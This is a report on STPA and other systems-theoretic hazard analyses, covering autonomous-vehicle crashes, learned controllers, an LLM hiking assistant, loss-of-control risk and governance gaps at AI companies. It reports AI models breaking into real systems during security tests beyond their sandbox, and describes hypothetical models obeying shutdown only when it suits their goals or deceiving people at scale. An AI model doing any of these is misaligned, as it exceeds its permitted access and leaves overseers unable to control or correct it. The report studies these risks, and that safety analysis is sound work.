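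After a wider search, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it has not yet studied as closely as the other three. It has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate all four.

The case resembles Uber's in that both companies switched off a protection to run a test and relied on another. Uber relied on the operator and Anthropic relied on the isolation of the environment, but neither checked well enough that the substitute was working.

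### How far does the pattern hold?

If the pattern requires every component to work as designed, only the Waymo case fits, and most of the evidence for that case comes from Waymo. In the other three cases, at least one component did something its developers did not want. But investigators did not trace any of the four losses to worn-out or broken hardware. The Uber classifier, for example, had a functional insufficiency, and its developers knew that an experimental system would make mistakes.

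All four accidents fit a weaker pattern, in which a component behaved in a way that the developers could have expected at least occasionally, and the rest of the system could not adequately handle it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed a similar pattern, although a faulty sensor reading triggered them.

Almost any accident fits the weaker pattern, a drawback it shares with STAMP itself. The argument is most convincing where the company already had the knowledge it needed, as Uber did about jaywalkers. It is less convincing for Cruise, because the public findings do not show whether anyone had considered that a person could be trapped under the car.

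Four well-known events cannot show how common the pattern is, because minor accidents rarely get a public investigation. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents that involved Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of these were rear-end collisions. Some may have been interaction accidents in which the test car braked in a way that the driver behind did not expect, but the figures do not show this. In another case, a test car hit a bent bollard that was sticking into its lane, which may simply have been due to poor perception.

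The table sorts the four main events by whether a better component would have prevented the loss with the rest of the design unchanged, and whether a better design would have prevented it even if the component had made the same mistake.

| Type of cause | Event | Would a better component have been enough? | Would a better design have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Waymo, 2025 | Only if the cars had needed far fewer checks | Yes, with a limit on waiting and a way to cope with many requests at once |
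| Poor component performance | None of the four; Cruise comes closest | – | – |
| Both | Uber, 2018 | Probably, if the software had recognised a pedestrian and predicted that she would cross | Probably, with the Volvo's brakes active or an attentive operator |
| Both | Cruise, 2023 | Yes for the dragging, but not for the first impact | Yes for the dragging, if the taxi had stayed still until someone had checked underneath |
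| Both | Anthropic, disclosed 2026 | Yes, if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that the systems were real | Yes, with an isolated environment |

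## What have analyses of systems with learned components found?

The Uber and Cruise investigations began after the crashes, but hazard analysis is meant to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. Several groups have tried to do this for systems with a learned component, using STPA or related methods. Their subjects range from an alarm for premature babies to the programming work of a whole AI company. Most of their findings concern the people and software around the model rather than the model itself.

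### Dangers that begin in development

Rismani and colleagues carried out STPA on three systems, each with a different kind of learned component:

- Dutch researchers were designing an alarm to warn clinicians of sepsis in premature babies before they suspected it. It used linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements.
- Canadian researchers were using reinforcement learning to set the doses of an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes. No person would approve each dose.
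- Artists were using image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, to plan videos.

The analysts drew three boundaries for each system, mostly around stages such as collecting data, building the model and using it. In many of the nine resulting control structures, the controllers were teams of developers. For example, a data team's decision about which measurements to keep is treated as a command, and the analyst can ask when that command would be unsafe.

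For the sepsis alarm, one answer is that the team might choose measurements that already reveal a clinician's suspicion. Suppose one is whether anyone had ordered a blood test for infection. In the old records, clinicians had ordered it for 90% of the babies with sepsis and 10% of the others. A model that predicted sepsis whenever the test had been ordered would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and would do just as well on records kept out of training. On the ward, the alarm would never sound before a clinician had ordered the test. More testing on the same kind of records would make the developers more confident without revealing this problem.

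Rismani and colleagues also found missing feedback between teams. The developers of an image generator often use data that another group collected and processed, and have no regular way to tell that group about problems. An analyst responsible for safety may not have time to examine the data before launch.

The analyses of the three systems covered 14 losses, only two of which involved death or injury. The others included loss of time, patients' privacy, a physician's reputation and artists' creativity. STPA allows such losses, but it is much harder for people to agree that an image generator has reduced creativity than that an aircraft has crashed.

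The most common unsafe control actions involved a malfunctioning controller, such as an insulin pump that could not release enough insulin. A failure-based method should also find that malfunction. The analysts had very different access to the three projects. For the sepsis alarm, they had one preliminary meeting and a published paper, while for the insulin controller they met two researchers monthly for eight months. Differences between the analyses may therefore reflect how much the analysts could learn about each project, as well as the kind of model.

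### Looking for causes inside a learned controller

The pedestrian detector was hardest to analyse in the last step of STPA, the search for causes. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version called DeepSTPA. A neural network processes an input in successive stages, called layers, and DeepSTPA describes the function of each layer so that the analyst can look for the root cause of a hazard there. It also adds data collection and model training to the control structure. The paper demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency braking system. Analysing layers requires knowing what each one does, which is often unclear.

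Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, used experiments instead. They simulated a drone that had to deliver a package in a forest, staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and flying no faster than 15 metres per second. They used reinforcement learning to train one controller for the whole mission, then analysed it as follows:

1. They divided the mission into take-off and cruising, avoiding obstacles, and landing. This let them test each phase separately without splitting up the controller.
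2. They listed the unsafe commands for a phase. Near a tree, the drone might not avoid it, might react too late or might not turn far enough. It might also swerve when there was no tree.
3. They flew the phase repeatedly in simulation, first in calm conditions and then with disturbances such as wind.
4. They matched the bad flights to the unsafe commands and set limits on the conditions in which the drone could operate.
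5. They changed the training to deal with the weaknesses, after which the analysis was to start again.

In the obstacle tests, the drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a point on the other. A penalty measured how far it broke the separation rule. At a distance of *d* metres from the tree, when *d* is below 0.25, the penalty is

−5 × (0.25 − *d*) / 0.25

A drone that passes at 0.20 metres loses one point, and one that touches the tree loses five.

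The table shows how often the drone got past a single tree. The last column is a rough estimate of how often it would get past ten in a row, assuming the same, independent chance at each tree.

| Wind (metres per second) | Success at one tree | Success at ten trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 60% |
| 9 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 18 | 40% | 0.01% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. This conclusion is too generous, because a 5% failure rate at each tree would be very high for a drone that has to cross a forest. Even the perfect score in still air came from only 20 flights, and a controller that failed 10% of the time would pass 20 in a row about one time in eight.

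The drone also broke the separation rule in still air, although every flight counted as a success. The analysts had listed coming too close to an obstacle as a hazard. Listing the hazards first was useful because the success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The effect of wind is weaker evidence for the method, because an engineer who didn't know STPA could also have tested the drone in wind.

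Testing each phase separately can miss dangers that carry over from one phase to the next. A drone that leaves open air too fast may reach the first tree in a state that the obstacle tests never included. Testing every combination of disturbances can also take millions of flights. The method lists eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow motors and fog. With five levels of each, there are 390,625 combinations, and flying each one 20 times would take about 7.8 million flights.

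The experiments show the conditions in which the drone is likely to fly too close, but Senczyszyn and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of why the network makes its decisions. They added three million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but have not published the results. All the flights were simulated, so a real drone might behave differently.

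### Enforcing constraints outside the learned component

Designers can try to stop a controller from flying too close to trees even if nobody can explain why it does. One way is to add a shield, a separate program that overrides unsafe commands. The drone's shield could measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and brake whenever the drone was about to come too close. This would put the 0.25-metre rule into ordinary software, which engineers can read and which doesn't change when they retrain the controller.

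A shield needs room to act. If the drone can brake at 10 m/s², it needs 11.25 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so the shield must brake at least 11.5 metres from the tree. If the sensors cannot see a tree until it is 3 metres away, the highest safe speed is

√(2 × 10 × 2.75) ≈ 7.4 metres per second

If a strong tailwind halves the braking, the limit falls to about 5.2. A shield designed without accounting for wind would therefore have the same weakness as the controller. Delays in the sensors and motors, which this calculation ignores, would lower the limit further.

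Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that shields work for known hazards but work poorly against unexpected behaviour. A shield can also conflict with the controller it protects, as the two safety functions did on the drone near the crane.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied the same idea to a much less dangerous product, a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. The assistant is a large language model with developer instructions and access to a trail database. As far as the researchers knew, it had no protections beyond those built into ChatGPT. They assumed from the start that the model was unreliable, because it can ignore instructions or invent facts, and they used STPA to design controls around it.

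The analysis covered controls that prevent a hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to lead to a loss, or make the loss less severe. One hazard was that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. To prevent this, ordinary software could compare each recommendation with an official list of closed trails. The designers could also show a warning, limit recommendations to easy trails in winter, or give hikers an emergency number.

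Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a day and 1% of them are for closed trails. If the list contains 95% of the closures, the check lets through about five bad recommendations a day instead of 100. If a new version of the model makes twice as many mistakes, about ten get through. The check makes the system much safer, but the number of bad recommendations that get through still depends on the model, and somebody has to keep the list up to date.

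New controls need analysis too. Hong and colleagues planned a dashboard on which staff could monitor the assistant, then asked how it could fail. Nothing ensured that anyone would look at it, and staff might stop paying attention after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for removing false ones, and a person to check every month that the operator was still doing the job.

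A language model suggested stakeholders, losses, hazards and controls for the analysis. It produced 1,159 hazards from 145 losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and then helped merge them into 50. That is still several times the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some entries describe a missing solution instead of a hazard, such as "system lacks a centralized dashboard". An analyst who starts from that entry will naturally recommend a dashboard without first asking what could go wrong and whether a dashboard is the best way to prevent it.

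Hong and colleagues then designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They left out dangerous trail conditions, which seem more likely to kill someone. Their work is a position paper with an illustrative example, and they do not report building the controls or testing them with users.

### What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

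A vaguer fear about control is that people could lose the ability to govern advanced AI systems at all. Barrett and colleagues used STAMP to make this fear more precise. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the term "loss of control" when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

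Barrett and colleagues start from the limits a controller is supposed to enforce. Control has been lost when a controlled system no longer stays within them. This is a broad definition, since it covers an overheating boiler as well as an AI that resists shutdown, but it lets an analyst look for causes in an ordinary control loop. Theirs has people supervising a process that contains an AI model. They went through the loop part by part and asked how the properties of AI could weaken control:

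- The people may have no adequate limits to enforce, because AI is developing faster than regulation.
- The model may process information so much faster than its supervisors that their commands arrive too late.
- The model may have goals its designers did not intend, and obey a shutdown command only when this does not interfere with them.

The paper presents a set of prompts for the last two steps of STPA and applies them to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. The prompts cover only the operation of a system, and leave out groups of AI agents, models that modify themselves, and the managers and regulators above the operators. The paper does not compare the prompts with other methods or claim that they are the best.

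A more basic objection is that if people cannot control a very advanced AI, a diagram of how they control it is false. Barrett and colleagues reply that the diagram could still help designers see that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. But it could do so only if the designers had other evidence that their commands would be ineffective, because the diagram would contain an arrow for the shutdown command whether or not the model would obey it.

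Barrett and colleagues also point out that people already use STPA to analyse organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of employees who together are far more capable than the executive. The comparison is only partly helpful, because employees have different interests and can report one another, while many copies of one model might all make the same mistake or deceive people in the same way. They accept that AI may differ from people in speed and in the scale on which it can deceive.

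### Who has the authority to stop a deployment?

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked at the managers whom Barrett and colleagues had left out. They studied an AI company that uses its own coding agents (models that write and run programs) to change its software. They defined loss of control more narrowly, as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop these changes in time to prevent serious harm.

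They applied STPA and FRAM, but their findings about governance came from a third method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis). Engineers use STECA early in a project, when the system exists only as a written concept. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, the responsibilities for safety are adequate, and the controllers coordinate with one another.

AI companies do not publish a document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company. They drew on the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other public reports and existing law. The analysis produced about 50 items that were incomplete or inconsistent. The public record described the technical controls in some detail but said much less about who was in charge of them. It named nobody to carry out four actions:

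- maintaining the policy on who and what has access to the company's systems
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The record also described four technical controls without identifying who sets their rules. One is a list of commands that an agent may run without asking. Reviewers check each change to the software separately, so they may never consider what all the changes together allow. Suppose the company adds 100 commands over two years, and each looks harmless by itself. An agent can combine them in 4,950 pairs, and nobody is responsible for checking whether any pair is dangerous.

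The most striking gap was that the record included a named controller who could expand a model's use, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, but none who could reduce it. In STPA's terms, the command "stop using this model" might never be given because everyone thinks it is someone else's job, as happened with the broken signal at the steelworks.

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, and they say that these companies may have people in all the missing roles. A company has little reason to publish the name of every committee. The gap in risk assessment matters more, because the law requires developers to assess risks and outsiders should be able to check that they do. A regulator could settle many of the questions fairly easily by asking companies who can order a pause, how quickly it would take effect and when they last practised it.

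### Asking people who know the system

Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry, a program called Avola that advises caseworkers on whether people qualify for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and has no learned component, so it is a useful comparison with the other systems.

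Eight people took part in the study: four from the city, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, which handles citizens' complaints, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them attended workshops, where each corrected and extended a map of the system. The researchers combined the six maps into one control structure and used it for an STPA.

Each group added what it knew. City staff added the political bodies that oversee Avola, while the civil society organisations added complaint channels missing from the register. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them said they thought about the human interest rather than systems, which was "a completely different way of thinking".

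One danger that emerged was that complaints might never lead to a correction. A complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the city does not keep figures on Avola's errors. An internal assessment described the errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Suppose Avola wrongly advises refusal for 60 people a year and 12 of them complain. If those complaints are spread at random among 30 caseworkers, about 94% of them will see one complaint or none. Each caseworker can deal with a complaint properly without anyone noticing that the cases have the same cause.

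In another scenario, Avola correctly applies the rules to out-of-date information about an applicant and advises refusal. The caseworker is supposed to notice the error, but caseworkers may trust a program that "simply" applies the law. They may also have to justify any decision that goes against its advice, which makes agreeing with the program less work than correcting it.

No caseworkers, welfare applicants or developers of Avola took part, although most of the scenarios concern them. De Troya and colleagues chose people who represent citizens' interests because such people have the expertise to examine the system. That choice is reasonable, but a few caseworkers could have told them whether disagreeing with Avola is as troublesome as they suspected.

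### What did the analysts have to change?

The table compares the changes each group made and gives one finding from each. In the table, "a test of the model" means running the learned component, or Avola's rules, on inputs and scoring the results.

| System | Main change to the method | A finding | Would a test of the model have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Control structures for stages of development | The data may reveal that a clinician already suspects sepsis | No, the model would score well |
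| Delivery drone | Simulated flights instead of reading the controller | The drone passes too close to trees | Yes, if the test measured distance |
| Trail assistant | A language model to suggest hazards and controls | Nobody has to look at the monitoring dashboard | No |
| People supervising an AI model | General prompts instead of one particular system | Supervisors may have no adequate limits to enforce | No |
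| Coding agents | A concept document compiled from public sources | The record names nobody who can reduce deployment | No |
| Avola | Outsiders helped to draw the control structure | Nobody looks for patterns in complaints | No |

Analyses of systems with learned components have made fairly small changes to existing methods. Carlucci and colleagues used STECA and STPA in their standard form and had to change only FRAM, which assumes that technology varies little in how it behaves. Rismani and colleagues first concluded that the concepts of STPA "apply readily" to AI. In a later version of their paper, they say that STPA needs targeted adaptations for models that are opaque, autonomous or complex in their output.

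The drone analysis needed the largest change because it was the only one in the table that tried to find out how a particular learned controller would misbehave. The others mostly analysed the people, rules and software around the learned component, where STPA works much as it does at a chemical plant. Avola supports this explanation, since an analysis of a program with fixed rules found the same kinds of danger, such as missing feedback and too much trust in a machine. Many of these findings would therefore still hold if engineers replaced the model with ordinary software. They are still useful, but they are not evidence that STPA can explain what a neural network will do.

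No study in the table had a second team analyze the same system with a different method, so these studies cannot show how much STPA added. The Veterans Affairs analysis has the same limitation.

### Has anyone checked the findings against later events?

None of these studies followed a system after deployment to see whether the predicted losses occurred. Rismani and colleagues compared their results with published research and asked experts about them. De Troya and colleagues read the city's internal assessment, which confirmed that the city did not track Avola's errors but did not show that anyone had wrongly lost benefits. Carlucci and colleagues planned to check their requirements against evidence such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, marking each requirement as supported, violated or unknown. They say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice.

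In July 2026, the month after the paper appeared, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its models. Nobody had verified that the test environment was isolated. That lapse resembles the paper's finding that the public record does not identify who sets the rules for technical controls. But the analysis did not predict the break-ins, which happened during security tests, not in the company's ordinary programming.

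A long list of findings will also match many incidents by chance. If each of 50 findings has an independent 5% chance of resembling a given incident, at least one will resemble it about 92% of the time. To test the predictions fairly, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a match, ask people who had not written the list to compare it with every incident at the company over several years, and count the incidents that matched nothing on it.

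## Does this kind of analysis find hazards that other methods miss?

Researchers have compared STPA with older methods on ordinary machines and software, and in several comparisons STPA found hazards that the older method had missed. This evidence is weaker than it appears because people who developed STPA took part in most of the comparisons, and some comparisons started with a system in which an older method had already missed something.

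### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. Their 21 students had some experience with software that controls machines, but little with safety analysis. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once:

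| System | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Group A | Group C | Group B |

This meant that no method could benefit from always having the most able group or the easiest system. Before each task, the group trained for two hours in the method, then had two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

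| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on the first two measures and took the longest. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The shares in the first row add up to 100%. This would happen if no two groups found the same requirement, which is unlikely when three groups study the same train doors. It would also happen if the researchers counted a requirement again each time another group found it. In that case, the shares measure how many requirements each group wrote, not how many only STPA could find. Lists of 44, 33 and 23 requirements would give the same shares whether the longest list contained everything on the other two or the lists had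 nothing in common.

The second row has a different weakness. The researchers sorted the requirements into types partly by Leveson's list of the ways control can go wrong. She built her method on that list, so the sorting is likely to favour it.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that fault trees and FMEA seem more efficient than STPA because they took less time. But the STPA groups also wrote more requirements. Per hour, they wrote about 23% of the total from all three methods, compared with about 21% for the FMEA groups and 16% for the fault tree groups.

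The experiment is small, with three results for each method, and experienced engineers might do better than students with any of the methods. Its strengths are that the groups were random and that STPA's originators did not run it.

### A fertiliser plant with a known flaw

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Kamran Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. It examined the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP and listed 436 actions, mostly about things like interlocks, alarms and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because there was no requirement for a valve supplying seal gas to close whenever a unit called the methanator shut down. The HAZOP team had not identified the need for this requirement.

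A separate team then applied STPA. The team knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. According to Leveson, it still identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that followed. Both teams found ordinary dangers such as a blocked valve.

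This comparison is good evidence that STPA could have found the flaw, but poor evidence about which method finds more flaws, because it began with a plant where HAZOP had already missed one. Suppose 100 plants have one serious flaw each, and each method independently finds 80 of the 100 flaws. If researchers apply STPA only to the 20 plants where HAZOP missed the flaw, STPA will find about 16 flaws to HAZOP's none, even though the methods are equally good. Starting with the flaws that STPA missed would favour HAZOP by the same margin.

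The result is more useful to a company that has already done a HAZOP and is deciding whether to add STPA, though that company would also want to know whether a second HAZOP team would have found the flaw. A company that wanted to replace HAZOP with STPA would need to know how many of the 436 actions the STPA team also produced, which Leveson does not report.

Leveson says that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist. She complains that in the published ones the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often beginners who do the analysis badly. This may well be true, since STPA is newer. But researchers need to decide who counts as competent before they see the results. Otherwise, they could blame any poor STPA result on the team. In the fertiliser study, the members of both teams had more than ten years' experience with the method they used.

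### The Black Hawk's warning system

The UH-60MU is a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the rotors. It can give its crew more than 200 warnings, cautions and advisories. *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) applied STPA to the ones connected with the electrical and flight control systems. The paper listed 126 unsafe control actions and compared its results with the helicopter's existing safety assessment, which other engineers had done with traditional methods.

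They report that STPA identified every hazard in the existing assessment for these two systems, and many more. Two of their examples involve a crew that lacks information:

- **Battery power.** If the batteries are the only source of power left, the crew must switch off equipment to gain enough time to land. The manuals told crews to disconnect unnecessary equipment, but not which equipment to choose or how much power each item used.
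- **De-icing.** If one of the main generators stops, the crew needs an auxiliary generator to keep ice off the rotor blades. The existing assessment noted that chafing could stop the auxiliary unit from starting. The STPA team also considered a crew whose auxiliary unit works. The crew acknowledges the generator warning before there is any ice, then does not switch on the auxiliary generator when ice appears.

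The hazard in the second example would be hard to find by listing failures of the auxiliary unit, because the unit works as designed. This supports the claim that STPA directs attention to different hazards than a list of failures does.

The claim that it found "many more" is harder to assess because Abrecht and colleagues, who include Leveson, do not count the extra dangers or show how likely each one is. They say a one-to-one comparison is impossible because the two analyses work at different levels of detail. The existing assessment also covered the whole helicopter, and a team that concentrates on two systems will naturally find more in them.

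### What the aviation regulators tried

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been considering STPA for more than a decade. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) method and results* (2013) assessed STPA for new air traffic concepts, using a method for spacing aircraft as the case study. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe a later, larger evaluation in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, which the FAA reissued in 2025.

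About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's civil aviation organisation and NASA. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA, then applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. They saw records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after they had finished.

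One system protects an aircraft on the ground from an engine that is stuck at high thrust. If a pilot abandons a take-off and one engine keeps pushing, the aircraft may leave the runway, so the software shuts the engine down. In flight, the same command could be catastrophic. The participants therefore asked what could make the software wrongly register that the aircraft was on the ground with an engine stuck at high thrust. vanHoudt and Thomas, in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, list three of the flaws they found, each of which could shut down both engines:

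- Two failures could combine in a way that engineers would not expect.
- A single failure could affect several software systems.
- Three systems could interact without any failure if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

Only the last flaw occurs when every part works as designed. The other two begin with failures, so STPA can also help with the accidents that older methods were designed to prevent.

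Software of this kind had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018. Neither event caused an accident, but in 2018 the aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing. Mechanics could not find the problem because no component had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the ones STPA had identified.

The exercise has the same weakness as the fertiliser study, because the standard methods had already missed these flaws. But Thomas and Van Houdt also describe a 2014 analysis at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, done before both shutdowns. Engineers applied STPA to a control system with the same purpose after two years of flight testing. They found a catastrophic flaw and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. The changes to software and procedures after the 2018 event matched those that the analysis had recommended.

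This is the best evidence in any of the comparisons, because nobody could have chosen the Rolls-Royce system based on events that had not yet happened. But the shutdowns occurred in other systems with the same function, and the account of how closely they matched relies on a later presentation by Thomas.

### What the regulators concluded

In a survey at the end, everyone who answered thought that STPA provided a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about automation and people. When asked whether it would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. Some had missed part of the discussion of the MAX. Most participants wanted STPA in safety assessments (87%) and expected this to happen (75%).

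These percentages would all fit a survey of 16 people, where 69% would be 11 people. The survey answers are also weaker evidence than the flaws the participants found. The participants already knew why the MAX had crashed, and the yes-or-no questions asked about STPA's benefits but not about what it might miss.

Thomas and Van Houdt note that the participants did not try STPA on a full certification project and that their answers were not the official positions of their agencies. They also report that an STPA team usually needs an experienced facilitator, who may have spent years learning to lead such projects. The FAA had too few staff with practical STPA experience and no specific criteria for judging the analyses that manufacturers submitted. The FAA staff therefore recommended that a joint team from the agency and industry try STPA on real applications.

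The participants also noticed that if a manufacturer tries a new method and finds a new danger, reporting it may delay the aircraft's approval. The manufacturer therefore has little reason to tell the regulator, and regulators get little experience with the method.

### Who chose the yardstick?

Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, was the first author of the FAA report and appears to have co-written the fertiliser study. His co-author on the FAA report, Van Houdt, was one of the project's sponsors at the agency. A new method's developers are often the only people willing to test it. They also have the strongest reasons to choose examples that suit it, though this does not make the results wrong.

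The FAA report lists 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. Nearly all the recorded conclusions are favourable, and most come from workshops for people who use STPA and related methods. An engineer who tried STPA and gave it up would have little reason to present there.

A further difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of a system's real hazards to score the methods against. K. Johnson's 2017 comparison, which Thomas and Van Houdt summarise, shows why this matters. Separate expert teams analysed a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft, one using STPA and the other using functional hazard analysis, a standard method in aviation. Johnson looked at nine ways in which controllers can coordinate badly:

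- The standard method missed five of them entirely. These accounted for about 45% of the known dangerous scenarios.
- For the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified.

It therefore found about 45% of the remaining 55%, or roughly a quarter of the total. The comparison favored STPA for the last four kinds of coordination, because the results were scored against STPA's own list. STPA could not miss anything on that list, and the other team could not get credit for a danger that only it had found.

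Even so, different people, including the researchers in Stuttgart, have mostly reached similar results on different systems. It is reasonable to believe that STPA finds some hazards that other methods miss, particularly those involving software and its operators. The evidence that it also finds everything the other methods find is much weaker, and comes mainly from the helicopter comparison, which covers only two systems.

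### Can engineers rank dangers without probabilities?

STPA does not estimate how likely a loss is. Critics object that engineers with a limited budget then cannot tell which danger to deal with first. For example, the helicopter analysis covered only two kinds of accident, serious damage to the aircraft and death or serious injury. All 126 unsafe control actions could lead to one or both, so severity does little to rank them.

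Abrecht and colleagues reply that analysts seldom know enough at an early stage to estimate probabilities, and that assigning them to software or human decisions "makes no technical sense". They also argue that ratings can mislead. The existing assessment rated loss of communications as a marginal hazard, but communication problems contributed to the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown. Losing the altitude, heading or airspeed display may be minor by itself, but losing several in fog could be fatal.

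These are good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but rough numbers can be enough. If each estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth, the estimates will rank two dangers correctly whenever one is more than 100 times as frequent as the other. Engineers can also estimate how often a software flaw will matter once they know what triggers it. For the flaw involving the thrust levers, they could use flight recordings to count how often pilots move the levers that fast in the relevant conditions.

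Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by probability and severity. This definition could help an engineer compare two designs for the same control, such as one with feedback and one without, but it does not show whether to spend the next million dollars on the de-icing procedure or the battery display.

The practical approach is to use STPA to find the scenarios, then estimate how often they occur where data exist. The US military's system safety standard already calls for engineers to assess and document risk. Abrecht and colleagues say STPA complies with the standard, but concede that it supports this step only indirectly.

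### How would anyone know that the list is complete?

Boeing used STPA on a system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces automatically during test flights. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, it did so partly because the chief pilot had asked the engineers to prove they had thought of everything that could go wrong. Boeing had already used the system for similar tests, but STPA still produced many new scenarios. These showed that the earlier list was incomplete, but they could not prove that the engineers had now thought of everything.

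Abrecht and colleagues argue, as Thomas did, that a computer can list every possible unsafe control action, although they accept that people must still work out the causes. But the list will omit the actions of any controller that the analysts left out of the control structure. Claims about STPA should therefore be modest, but this limit doesn't favor fault trees or HAZOP, which cannot prove completeness either.

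Analysts can at least estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some of them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Hazards can be treated in a similar way. If two analysts work separately and list *a* and *b* hazards, with *m* hazards on both lists, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose two analysts each list 40 hazards and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 24, or about 67. Together they have listed 56, so about 11 are missing. The estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two people with the same training tend to find the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, so the true number missing is probably higher. Pairing an STPA analyst with a HAZOP analyst should reduce this problem.

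### Would another analyst get the same answer?

The two imaginary analysts agreed on 24 of their 56 hazards, or 43%. If real analysts differ this much, the results of comparing one STPA team with one HAZOP team may reflect differences between the teams more than differences between the methods.

Thomas and Van Houdt report that the Rolls-Royce system later became a case study for measuring how consistent STPA is. Practitioners with standard training consistently found its flaws, including the catastrophic one, while teams using the standard aviation processes overlooked them. This is encouraging, but they give no rate of agreement. Analysts who all found the catastrophic flaw could still disagree about most of the other items on their lists.

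The importance of the facilitator suggests that skill matters a lot. The FAA report advises teams to have an expert review the results and look for gaps. This probably improves the analysis, but it makes it harder to know whether a company without such an expert would benefit as much. To find out, researchers could give the same design to ten STPA teams and ten HAZOP teams, then compare how much results vary among teams using the same method with how much they differ between methods.

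### Cost and the use of language models

The evidence is mixed on whether STPA takes more work than other methods. In Stuttgart, STPA took about 23% longer than FMEA and 32% longer than fault trees. At the fertiliser plant, the STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. If that time means working hours per person, STPA needed less than a quarter of the labour.

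Experience may explain some of the difference, since the students had just learned the method. The purpose of the analysis matters too. A HAZOP team that works through a plant pipe by pipe will spend many hours on routine hazards, but that time is worthwhile if it prevents a leak. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard methods, particularly once people have experience with it, but that researchers still need to compare its cost with HAZOP's. That comparison should include the cost of training analysts and finding a facilitator.

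Language models could reduce the labour by drafting lists of hazards and unsafe control actions, as one did for the hiking assistant. But people who read such a list first may consider fewer possibilities themselves. Suppose two analysts each miss 30% of the hazards. If they work independently, together they will miss only 9%. If they both start from the same model's list and never look beyond it, they will miss everything the list omits, which could be 30%. A team can reduce this risk by having each person write a list before anyone sees the model's.

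### Fewer accidents?

Finding more hazards is useful only if engineers then remove them. None of these comparisons tests whether systems analysed with STPA have fewer accidents.

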